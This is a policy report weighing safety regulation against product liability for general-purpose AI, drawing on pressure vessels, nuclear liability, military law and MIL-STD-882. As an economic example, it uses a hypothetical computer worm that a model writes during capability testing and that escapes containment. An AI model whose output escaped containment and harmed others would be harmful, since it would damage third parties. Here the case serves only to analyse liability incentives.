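# Preventing Harm or Assigning Responsibility: Do Military and Industrial Safety Standards Transfer to AI?

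## Preventing harm and assigning responsibility for it

Law deals with dangerous technology in two main ways. Ex ante regulation requires precautions before any harm occurs, such as a licence, an inspection or a minimum thickness of steel. Ex post liability makes those legally responsible for harm pay for it afterwards. Airlines, nuclear operators and chemical plants work under extensive ex ante rules, many of which refer to technical standards, and also face claims for damages when something goes wrong. Armed forces have developed similar safety rules for their own equipment. People disagree about how much of this would work for general-purpose AI, meaning a model that can do many kinds of task and that other companies build into products its developer did not specify.

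The disagreement sharpened in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on companies to slow AI development and asked the US government for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the idea. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's "AI and crypto czar" until March, told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but without an antitrust waiver (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes the rest of his message: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability." Product liability is the law that holds manufacturers responsible for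 injuries caused by their defective products.

A few days later Sacks shared an interview in which Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the technology company Palantir, called for AI companies to be held liable and attacked regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) agreed about liability but argued that it was no reason to oppose regulation, since aviation has and needs both. Karen Kornbluh, a former director of the National AI Office, wrote that the car, drug and financial services industries also combine government standards with verification, incident investigation and liability "both for violations and for harms".

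Sacks's position was less absolute than this exchange suggests. In an interview that week, he was willing to accept some transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report. Some on the left also favored liability. Sacks said he agreed with Lina Khan, a Democratic appointee who once chaired the Federal Trade Commission. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) covers her call to enforce existing law against AI firms.

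Andy Kessler argued for liability in the *Wall Street Journal* the same month. Chisholm (2026) made a similar case in October in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*. Chisholm argues that many feared harms never happen and nobody foresees many of the real ones, so rules that legislators write in advance tend to miss the risks that matter. Regulators also have an incentive to be cautious, because they take the blame when a drug they approved kills someone but not when patients die because a drug was delayed. Large firms can absorb compliance costs that put startups out of business. Fraud, negligence and discrimination laws already apply to AI, and judges develop them by deciding real disputes. Chisholm would still accept a rule before any injury occurs, provided that lawmakers name the danger, show where current law falls short and fit the remedy to it.

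Brock reports in *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* (2026) that Lonsdale told a Reuters event on 25 September that the regulation Anthropic and OpenAI favour could hand policy to an oligopoly. Lonsdale was arguing against the apparent interest of Anthropic, in which he holds a small stake.

In May 2023, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told Altman and Marcus at a hearing that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. Marcus answered that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, including on copyright. Hawley replied that the threat of a $100 billion lawsuit is itself a powerful tool. By 2026, according to Marcus, Hawley had come to support both liability and regulation.

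Marcus goes too far in calling liability "pointless" without the right regulation, because courts have already applied ordinary law to AI. In 2024, as Chisholm notes, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada negligent over a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court dismissed the defence that users can check for themselves. These cases were easy in one respect, because each company had shown the public a statement through its own service, so nobody had to trace the harm through a chain of developers and customers. A harder problem for Chisholm's argument is that law develops through cases only after harm has occurred, and an accident on the scale of a reactor meltdown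 needs to be prevented the first time.

### Three meanings of responsibility

People on every side of this dispute say that AI companies should be "responsible", but they do not all mean the same thing. Sacks, in an interview summarised by 凤凰网, said the companies have a basic obligation to make sure their products are safe. Responsibility in this sense is a duty to prevent harm, and it applies even when nothing has gone wrong.

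Responsibility can also mean blame, the judgement that someone did wrong and perhaps deserves punishment. In *On the Money*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) argues that AI companies are failing to control a product they know to be dangerous, and that their managers should face fines, prosecution and jail, like drunk drivers. Criminal law of this kind can also be a precaution against harm, since the police can arrest a drunk driver who has hit nobody.

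The remaining meaning of responsibility is the obligation to pay, which can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy. Under strict liability, a victim who proves that a defective product caused the injury does not also have to prove that the maker was careless. The European Union will apply this rule to stand-alone software from 9 December 2026.

The duty to prevent harm, the blame for it and the obligation to compensate the victims often fall to different people. A maintenance engineer may have the duty to inspect a machine, a manager who cancelled the inspection may deserve the blame, and an insurer may compensate the victims. Brock quotes Lonsdale's remark about autonomous weapons that "There's always a person responsible who is in charge of whatever system". This assigns duty, and probably blame, to whoever approved the weapon, but leaves open who compensates the victims.

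### A tank of compressed air

A simple machine shows what regulation and liability each do, and when. Take a steel tank that holds compressed air in a factory. The air pushes outward and stretches the wall, and for a thin-walled cylinder the stress in the steel is roughly

stress = pressure × radius ÷ wall thickness.

Suppose the pressure is 1 megapascal (about ten times that of the atmosphere), the radius 500 millimetres and the wall 5 millimetres thick. The stress is then 100 megapascals. Ordinary structural steel begins to deform permanently at around 250, so the new tank has plenty of margin. But compressed air carries moisture, which rusts the tank from the inside, and once the wall is down to 2 millimetres the stress reaches 250 megapascals.

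Ex ante regulation applies to this tank long before it bursts. The law may set a minimum wall thickness, require the maker to test every tank before sale, and require the owner to fit a relief valve and let an inspector measure the wall every few years. An owner who skips the inspection breaks the law even if the tank lasts another thirty years.

Ex post liability applies after harm has occurred. If a tank bursts and shatters a visitor's arm, the visitor can bring a claim. The court then determines what failed, whether the maker sold a defective tank or the owner neglected a sound one, and how much the responsible party must pay for the injury. If the tank never bursts, there is no injury to claim for, even if its wall is badly rusted.

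Preventing harm and assigning responsibility for it overlap in time. A maker who expects to pay for bursts has a reason to use thicker steel today, though the strength of that reason is a question for the economics of liability. A court deciding whether the owner was careless will often consider whether the owner followed the inspection rules.

Safety engineers call a condition that could lead to an accident a *hazard*. An example is a pressurised tank whose wall is rusting thin. The US military calls an accident a *mishap* if it causes death, injury, damage or loss. *Risk* combines the severity of a possible mishap with its probability. Two equally rusty tanks present the same hazard, but one beside a canteen carries more risk than one in an empty yard. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the chosen precautions are in place. It is never quite zero, because a valve can stick and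 an inspector can miss rust.

*System safety* is the engineering discipline of finding hazards in a whole system, including its people and organisation, and removing or controlling them. A system safety engineer would examine the organisation as well as the equipment, and might find that the purchasing department switched to a cheaper relief valve with a different setting, or that the production manager's bonus depends on never stopping the line for an inspection.

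All of this is manageable for a pressure tank partly because its maker knows what it is for and stamps a maximum pressure on it. The developer of a general-purpose model has no equivalent limit to specify, because the same model may draft a contract in one office and write hospital software in another, and the severity and probability of a mishap depend on the use.

### What a technical standard is

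Much ex ante regulation consists of technical standards, which are written requirements for a product, process or organisation, specific enough that someone can check whether they are met. Committees of engineers, often from the industry concerned, write most standards. A standard becomes compulsory only when a law, contract or customer demands it.

A *design standard* prescribes how to build a product. For example, it might require the wall of a tank with a given radius and pressure to be at least 5 millimetres thick. Anyone with a gauge can check this. But the committee writing the standard must already know which features make the product safe, and the standard can block a better design, such as a tank with thinner walls of stronger steel.

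A *performance standard* prescribes a result and leaves the means to the maker. It might require the tank to hold one and a half times its working pressure without permanent deformation. At that pressure, 1.5 megapascals, the formula gives a stress of 250 megapascals when the wall is 3 millimetres thick, so a tank with a thinner wall fails the test. In ordinary service, the wall would have to be as thin as 2 millimetres before the tank began to deform. The extra millimetre is the safety margin. The maker may use any steel and any shape, but the standard works only if the test predicts how the tank will behave in use.

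A *management standard* prescribes how an organisation must run its work. For example, it might require a company to keep a register of its tanks, name a person in charge of inspections and investigate every leak. Writing this kind of standard requires the least knowledge of the product, so it is the easiest kind to write for a new technology. Its weakness is that a company can keep perfect registers and still have dangerous tanks.

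The same division works for AI. A rule that an AI agent must run on a computer without internet access during testing is a design requirement. A limit on how often a model may give usable instructions for a weapon is a performance requirement, and a rule that a developer must record and review incidents is a management requirement. Real standards usually mix all three, so it helps to ask what someone has to know for each clause to be useful.

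### When a safety mechanism transfers

Marcus and Kornbluh are right that aviation combines regulation with liability, so the two are compatible. But that doesn't show that the procedures for certifying airliners would be useful for language models. A determined writer can make almost any comparison between AI and aircraft look apt or silly, so this report uses a stricter test: a mechanism *transfers* if the conditions that make it work in its first domain also hold for AI.

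A pressure test, for example, works for tanks because load has a single scale, pressure, and a tank that survives a high pressure will survive every lower one. It also works because the customer installs the same tank that was tested. The first condition probably does not hold for a chatbot. Nobody has a single scale that ranks prompts by how demanding they are, so good behaviour under a hard test does not guarantee good behaviour under an easier one. The second condition fails whenever a customer connects the model to new tools after the test. Testing can still be useful, but a pass provides less information about a chatbot than about a tank, and anyone who borrows the method has to say what will make up the difference.

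Sometimes a law can create a missing condition. If investigators cannot reconstruct an accident because nobody kept records, a legislature can require records.

Liability, like regulation, has to be shown to fit AI. It too developed in other settings, where products had defects that an expert could identify, victims could show what had injured them, and sellers had enough money to pay. Supporters of liability sometimes write as though it were the default and only regulation had to be shown to fit.

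### Borrowing from the nuclear age

Nuclear technology is the best-documented source of such borrowing. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that explicitly draws lessons for AI from nuclear history or policy, and reviewed 43 studies. They cover four areas: the early development and governance of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The count shows that the analogy is well established, but not how common it is in AI governance research as a whole, because Hatz selected only studies that use it. Hatz points out that the European Union's AI Act borrows from product safety law instead.

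Few of the uses that Hatz describes involve copying a rule. Some researchers borrow concepts, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side attacks because both would perish. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rivals hold back from a bid for AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's computing infrastructure. Others look for warnings. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they reach powerful AI, because ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. Researchers also mostly read the failure of the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities, as a warning.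 But they also see in it a reminder that governments once seriously discussed giving up such a technology, and some now cite that precedent when they put forward equally ambitious proposals for AI.

Critics reply that the two technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, whereas AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the development, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that they matter less than critics think, because a concept or warning can be useful even when the technologies are too different for policies to transfer directly, and so can the finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

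That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not justify copying a nuclear control. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, proposes that cooperating states regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that do not join. Advanced chips take the place of enriched uranium or plutonium. The restriction works only if building a dangerous model requires large numbers of chips that governments can track, and nuclear history cannot establish that it does.

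## How far the threat of liability prevents accidents

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that American tort law, under which people sue for injuries and damaged property, already applies to AI developers. In its hypothetical example, a company testing a new model's hacking ability asks it to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment, spreads to millions of machines and does enormous damage. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, and the company may have breached it if its containment was careless. But a court would decide that only after the worm had spread. Whether the threat of a lawsuit would have led the company to build better containment depends largely on what it stood to lose.

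Suppose, for illustration, that the worm has a 1% chance of escaping and would do $10bn of harm if it did. Better containment costs $40m and cuts the chance to 0.2%. The expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) falls from $100m to $20m, so the containment is worth $80m to society, twice its cost.

### How expected damages induce precaution

Economists who study liability start from the same sum. In the basic model that Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out, x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h is the harm. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

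x + p(x)h,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. For the worm, the total is $100m without the containment and $60m with it.

Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Its expected costs are the same as society's, so it installs the containment because those costs are $60m with it and $100m without it. Under negligence, the company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. If the court would expect the containment, the company spends $40m and owes no damages if it installs it, but expects to pay $100m in damages if it doesn't, so it installs the containment under this rule too. The economist John Brown proved in 1973 that both rules lead to the best level of care, provided that courts set the standard correctly and injurers pay in full.

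Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it also has to work out what the containment would have cost, how much it would have reduced the risk, and what the company actually did. Some precautions are almost impossible to check afterwards, such as Shavell's example of how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror.

Negligence also gives a company no reason to limit how often it does something risky. Each time a careful developer runs the worm test, it still imposes $20m of expected harm on other people. It would pay for this harm under strict liability but not under negligence, so under negligence it will run too many tests. This could matter a good deal for AI, where the number of dangerous experiments and releases may be as important as the care taken with each one.

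American courts apply negligence to most accidents and keep strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that building frontier models might conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to add activities to this category.

### Companies that cannot pay and victims who do not sue

All of this assumes that the company can pay $10bn. Suppose it has only $1bn to lose. Under strict liability, the containment cuts its expected loss from $10m to $2m, and the company won't spend $40m to save $8m. Such a company is *judgment-proof*, meaning that it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. A company will install the containment only if it has at least $5bn to lose, because removing 0.8 percentage points of risk then saves it at least the $40m that the containment costs.

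Under negligence the threshold is a little lower, at $4bn, because a company that installs the containment escapes liability altogether and so avoids the whole 1% chance of paying. Shavell shows more generally that a negligence rule can still induce proper care from a company whose assets fall somewhat short of the harm.

The chance of a successful lawsuit matters in the same way. This table shows the damages the company can expect to avoid by installing the containment. The containment is worth buying if that figure is at least $40m.

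| Amount the company can lose | Strict liability, suit certain | Strict liability, 50% chance of suit | Negligence, suit certain | Negligence, 50% chance of suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $8m | $4m | $10m | $5m |
| $4.5bn | $36m | $18m | $45m | $22.5m |
| $10bn or more | $80m | $40m | $100m | $50m |

Under strict liability, even a very rich company only breaks even on the containment when half of such accidents lead to a suit. If only 40% did, it would save $32m and skip the containment.

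People harmed by AI will probably sue less often than they could. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses a model to help steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. A victim who does find out must still connect the loss to something the developer did, even though another company may have modified the model and a third may have built the product. If millions of people each lose a small amount, few will think a lawsuit is worth the trouble.

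Courts could make up for harms that never lead to a lawsuit by raising damages in the cases they do hear. If injurers pay for a harm h only a fraction q of the time, damages of h/q make their expected payment equal to h (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*). With a 40% chance of suit, damages for the worm's $10bn of harm would have to be $25bn. This is a standard economic argument for punitive damages, which exceed what compensates the victim. Raising damages works only if the company can pay the $25bn, so a low chance of suit makes the judgment-proof problem worse.

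### Developers worth a trillion dollars

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examined whether AI developers could survive an unexpected $20bn liability, roughly the most Trout thinks commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, because that would depend on whether investors put in more money or were scared off.

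That doubt is out of date for Anthropic. Trout put the company's value at about $60bn, but by late 2026 it was worth more than $1 trillion. At that valuation, it could raise $10bn by issuing new shares worth less than 1% of the company.

A developer of that size would install the containment even if the worm threatened $10tn of harm instead of $10bn. The $5bn threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the reduction in probability, so it does not depend on the size of the harm. Liability is therefore a fairly reliable way to get a trillion-dollar company to take cheap precautions, but not expensive ones. If an accident would do $10tn of harm, cutting its probability by 0.8 percentage points is worth $80bn to society, but a company with $1tn to lose would spend at most $8bn on it. Delaying a flagship model for several months could easily cost more than that.

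A high share price also does not guarantee that a company could compensate victims. The price reflects the profits investors expect, and an accident that drove away customers or led governments to ban the product would destroy much of that value just as the claims came in. The company would still have an incentive to take care, because its shareholders would lose a great deal.

Large companies can also put a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets, or sell a model to small firms that deploy it. One remedy is *vicarious liability*, which makes a party with some control over the injurer pay for the injurer's accidents. In Shavell's examples, a contractor is liable for a small subcontractor's accidents and a lender for a borrower's, which gives them a reason to insist on safety devices or refuse to lend. A developer that was liable for its customers' accidents would have a similar reason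 to choose carefully who gets access. The drawbacks are more litigation and the time spent working out who might be liable for whom.

Trout used to treat the judgment-proof problem as the main one, but came to think that other things matter more. Trout expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash in case of an accident. Developers are racing for a market that they believe will be enormous, and a startup that falls behind may not survive long enough to be sued. The founders also tend to be optimists. This is a guess about two people's psychology, but it points to a real gap in the liability model, which assumes that companies estimate the risk correctly. If they don't, liability can have a perverse effect, because the company that most underestimates the danger of its AI system will be the keenest to release it. Van der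 Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the prize wins it.

### Shavell's comparison with regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with safety regulation on four considerations: the injurer's ability to pay, the chance of a suit, who knows more about the risk, and how much each system costs to run.

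Liability often has an advantage over regulation because companies usually know more about their precautions than regulators do. A regulator who doesn't know what a precaution costs or how well it works will demand too much from some companies and too little from others. Strict liability leaves that calculation to the company. AI developers know more about their own models than any agency does, but they know less about what a hospital or a bank has connected those models to, and the deployers who know that often can't see how the model works. Nobody has good figures for the rarest and worst accidents.

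Running costs are harder to compare. Regulators have to inspect everyone, while courts deal only with accidents. If a hundred developers each had a 1% chance of an accident this year, inspectors would visit a hundred laboratories and a court would, on average, examine one. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that courts can therefore afford to examine behaviour in more detail. But each lawsuit is expensive. By the estimates Shavell cites, lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. If a harm affects millions of people a little at a time, as air pollution does, case-by-case litigation can easily cost more than regulation.

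Shavell concluded in 1984 that society was broadly sensible in leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating activities with large hazards to health or the environment.

On this view, supporters of liability are largely right about AI's everyday mistakes. Schneier cites tests that found errors in about 10% of Google's AI search summaries, which he calculates would come to some 16,000 wrong answers every second. One summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he has sued in Ontario. No agency could write a rule for every false statement a search engine might make about someone. MacIsaac knows what the summary said about him and that Google produced it, and Google can pay damages. If enough people brought such claims, Google would have to decide how much to spend on accuracy, and it has far better information for that decision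 than a regulator does.

There are also political arguments for liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges can assess each case on its facts after the technology has changed, whereas a regulator has to keep rewriting its rules. Companies may also find it harder to influence courts in many states than one agency. And a company that could be liable even after following every rule has a reason to do more than the rules require. Van der Merwe and colleagues would still choose regulation if they had to pick one, largely because of the worst accidents. Tort cases are slow, and most end in settlements that create no precedent. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider such large damages unfair.

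### Using liability and regulation together

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that combining liability with regulation generally works better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers sometimes escape paying. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion because, under negligence, a company has to guess how much care a court will later demand. This problem remains even when the company is rich and the victims always sue.

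In their model, the company minimises

C(x) + R(x)A(x),

where C(x) is the cost of care, A(x) is the expected harm, and R(x) is the probability that the court will demand more care than x. Extra care makes an accident less likely and also improves the company's chances in court. If the company has a good idea of where the court will draw the line, the second effect can push it to take too much care, since a little more spending makes it much safer from liability. If it has almost no idea, a little more spending barely changes its chances and it takes too little care. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in the working paper of the same title, give a new technology as their example of great uncertainty. They had genetic engineering in mind, but a court deciding how carefully someone should have tested a general-purpose model would have at least as little to go on.

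Even a surprisingly lax minimum standard can correct this. In the worm example, the company might also have the option of partial containment, which costs $10m and cuts the chance of escape to 0.8%. The company thinks there is a 60% chance that a court would require no containment, a 10% chance that it would require partial containment and a 30% chance that it would require full containment. If the company does nothing, it expects to pay 40% of $100m, or $40m. If it chooses partial containment, it expects to pay $10m plus 30% of $80m, or $34m. Full containment costs $40m. The company therefore chooses partial containment, although full containment is best for society.

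Now a regulator makes partial containment compulsory. Kolstad and colleagues assume that the company rules out the first possibility and scales up the other two in proportion, to 25% and 75%. Partial containment then costs $10m plus 75% of $80m, or $70m, so the company pays $40m for the full version. This is why they recommend setting the standard below the level that would be right if there were no liability. (Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, supplied a mild assumption that the proof had lacked.)

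The result depends heavily on how the company reacts to the rule. It might instead conclude that partial containment is now officially enough, and shift the whole 60% to that option. Partial containment would then still cost $34m, and the company would do nothing more. A lax minimum standard is therefore safer where courts treat compliance as evidence of care but not as a complete defence. Where companies already take too much care because they fear the courts, a minimum standard makes things worse.

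### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could also require developers to insure against harm they could not afford to compensate. Few would buy this insurance voluntarily, because most of the premium would protect other people. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, the $1bn company would have to pay $100m for $10bn of cover, while its own expected loss without insurance is only $10m.

If the company has to buy insurance and the insurer can check the containment, installing it cuts the premium from $100m to $20m. The company installs it to save the $80m, just as a company with $10bn of its own would. But if the insurer can't check, the premium is the same with or without containment. The company then has nothing at stake, and even the original $8m incentive disappears. Insurers call this *moral hazard*. Shavell notes that where insurers cannot observe how much care a company takes, a legislature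 may do better to forbid liability insurance than to require it.

So the case for compulsory insurance depends on insurers being good inspectors. They have been in some industries, where they have audited companies, enforced their own safety codes and paid for safety research. In others, they have cut prices to win customers or rewarded superficial compliance. Trout examines what separates these outcomes and finds the most promise in insurance against AI catastrophes. Ordinary policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so most of the economy has no cover for them. An insurer also gains no market share when a model is released early.

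Trout proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophes and leaving routine errors to the market. The cover would come from a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own jointly. Developers underinvest in basic safety research partly because their rivals benefit from it too, and a mutual would spread the cost of that research among them. Trout would also bar a company from using an insurer that it alone owns, since that would amount to insuring itself.

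Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although it did not fund the research. A more basic problem with the proposal is that insurers learn to price risks from claims, and AI catastrophes have produced none. A mutual's engineers might still be better than a regulator's at judging a test environment, but they would have to be willing to refuse cover to one of the companies that own the mutual. A $20bn policy would also add little to the resources of a trillion-dollar developer.

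### Punitive damages for near misses

Some harm would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, and might leave no working court to order payment. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed charging companies for this risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a limited accident that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company risked. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that condition.

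The arithmetic is attractive. Take the $1bn company again, and suppose that for every catastrophic escape there are 20 minor ones, each doing $5m of damage. A catastrophe would leave $9bn of harm unpaid. Spread over 20 minor escapes, that comes to $450m each. If containment prevents minor escapes in the same proportion as catastrophic ones, it reduces their probability from 20% to 4%, which saves the company an expected $72m in punitive damages. Together with the original $8m, this makes $80m, exactly what the containment is worth to society. (This ignores the $5m claims themselves and the small chance of having to pay for both kinds of escape.)

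To set the damages, though, a court has to know how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. If there are 200 rather than 20, the right figure is $45m. If there are two, it is $4.5bn, and the company can't pay. A jury would have to estimate this ratio, which is the quantity that regulators and insurers find hardest to estimate. The remedy also does nothing about a catastrophe that arrives without a near miss.

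American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. An award of $450m for $5m of damage would be 90 times the compensatory damages. A statute that set out the calculation in advance might make such an award easier to defend. The company would also have a strong reason to hide near misses.

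### Harm that nobody foresees

Supporters of stronger liability can cite the difficulty of predicting harm from AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) starts from the premise that nobody can reliably anticipate what AI systems will do once people connect them to other systems and use them in new settings. Impact assessments and audits can only check for harms that someone has thought of. Tran concludes that lawyers and policymakers have put too much effort into prevention and too little into what happens after harm occurs. Tran looks instead to strict liability, compensation funds and shared insurance, with particular attention to harm that crosses borders. If a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a local court can probably deal with the company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is also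 responsible.

Tran is right that a list of prohibited hazards will be incomplete. But the threat of damages, however large, cannot make a developer take a specific precaution against a harm it cannot foresee. Negligence law helps little, because courts usually reject claims for unforeseeable injuries. Strict liability can still help, because a company that must pay even for harms it did not foresee has a reason to look for them in advance, release models more gradually and run fewer risky experiments. A negligence standard tends to miss these kinds of behaviour.

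The rest of Tran's argument is about compensation. It is a good argument for making sure that victims are paid, but it is less clear that they should have to sue for the money. Shavell points out that ordinary insurance compensates people far more cheaply than lawsuits do, so liability is worth the expense only if it also reduces risk.

### Nuclear power

The United States has limited liability for nuclear accidents since 1957. Private companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not offer enough cover. Congress therefore passed the Price-Anderson Act, which originally combined $60m of private insurance with a government promise of up to $500m more, and capped total liability at the combined $560m.

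The modern version has two layers of cover. The operator of each large reactor site carries about $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to roughly $160m per reactor, which brings the total to about $16bn. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress has promised to consider what to do about any further harm. In exchange, operators give up several legal defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, and in 2024 Congress extended the system to 2065.

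An operator's liability for a $100bn accident is thus no greater than for a $16bn one, and insurers and other operators pay most of the bill. The operator would also lose its reactor, which is a strong reason to take care, but that loss doesn't grow with the number of people living downwind. Most prevention therefore has to come from federal licensing and inspection. The shared second layer does give every operator a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants, and Trout hopes to recreate that interest with a mutual for AI.

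The Price-Anderson Act is a poor precedent for capping AI developers' liability before regulating them. Congress could accept a weaker threat of liability because nobody may run a commercial reactor without a licence from a federal regulator. AI developers in the United States need no comparable licence to train or release a model.

### The armed forces

Soldiers have even less recourse to the courts. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the estate of an army officer killed in a barracks fire argued that the Army knew or should have known that the heating plant was defective. In a companion case, an army surgeon had left a towel inside a soldier's abdomen. The Supreme Court held that members of the armed forces cannot sue the government for injuries that arise out of their service. They and their families instead receive military and veterans' benefits, which do not depend on fault. Congress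 relaxed the rule slightly in 2019 by allowing claims for malpractice in military hospitals, but service members bring these claims to the Defense Department rather than to a court.

The benefits cost the government money, but no judge examines whether the Army should have repaired the heating. The Army has to find that out through its own inspections and safety rules.

An injured soldier might try suing the manufacturer instead. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash at sea in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outward, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded $725,000. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court voted five to four to recognise a defence for military contractors. A contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved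 reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to it but not to the government. Without the last condition, the defence would give contractors a reason to conceal dangers.

The justices reasoned that choosing a military design means trading safety against combat performance, which is the government's decision, and that contractors would add the cost of lawsuits to their prices. The defence therefore applies only if the government actually made the choice. The Court explained that if an official orders a standard helicopter by model number, the government has shown no particular interest in which way the hatch opens.

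An armed force that buys a general-purpose model is often in the same position as that official. The developer trained the model for millions of other customers, and no officer approved the way it responds to an ambiguous order. A contractor would have a better defence if the military had specified the model's behaviour in detail, but a reasonably precise specification is hard to write for a model that people will use in ways nobody has listed.

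## How a military safety standard works

American service members can rarely sue over unsafe equipment, so the armed forces have to find most of its faults themselves. For decades they relied heavily on a method engineers called "fly-fix-fly". Pilots flew a new aircraft, investigators studied the crashes, the manufacturer corrected the design, and pilots flew it again. This was tolerable when a crash destroyed one aircraft and designers could apply what they learned to thousands of others.

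Waiting for accidents to reveal faults was a poor way to develop nuclear ballistic missiles. In 1962, Air Force missile engineers wrote one of the first system safety specifications, which required contractors to look for hazards during design. Over the next two years, four Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos during propellant exercises, which gave engineers more reason to find the remaining faults early.

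The Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-882, its first system safety standard, in July 1969. *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (Smith, 2008) calls it the "bible" of system safety for defence procurement. According to Walker (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, the Department replaced a prescriptive edition in 2000 with one that specified "what, not how", as part of a wider reform of defence purchasing. The 2012 edition restored task descriptions, which a contract can include or leave out.

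MIL-STD-882 is mainly a management standard. It prescribes how a programme must look for hazards, rate them, reduce them and decide whether to accept the risk that remains. It sets no minimum wall thickness, and no minimum accuracy for target-recognition software. The same document can therefore apply to a torpedo, a radar and a fuel truck, and also to a neural network, although it doesn't describe how neural networks fail.

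### The edition in force

The current edition is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), amended in September 2023. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still used the amended edition in its 1 May 2026 safety rules for one test centre.

The standard covers machine learning, because it defines software as instructions and data that enable a computer to perform computational or control functions, and it explicitly includes commercial off-the-shelf products. But it has no guidance on machine learning, as Green (2023) noted in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, a presentation to a defence industry conference. Green quoted the cover letter of a draft successor, 882F, which an Air Force office wrote in January 2021. The letter described the existing guidance on AI as "woefully lacking". The draft's own scheme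 for rating AI functions was unfinished.

The Department then set up a working group to decide whether to revise, replace or cancel the standard. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a technical team had found 62 gaps in the 2012 text. A new edition would follow only if the working group recommended one and a standardisation council approved it. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reported that the 2023 amendment added the risk of harm to civilians and made minor edits. The amendment did not fill the gap on AI.

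### A camera and a gun

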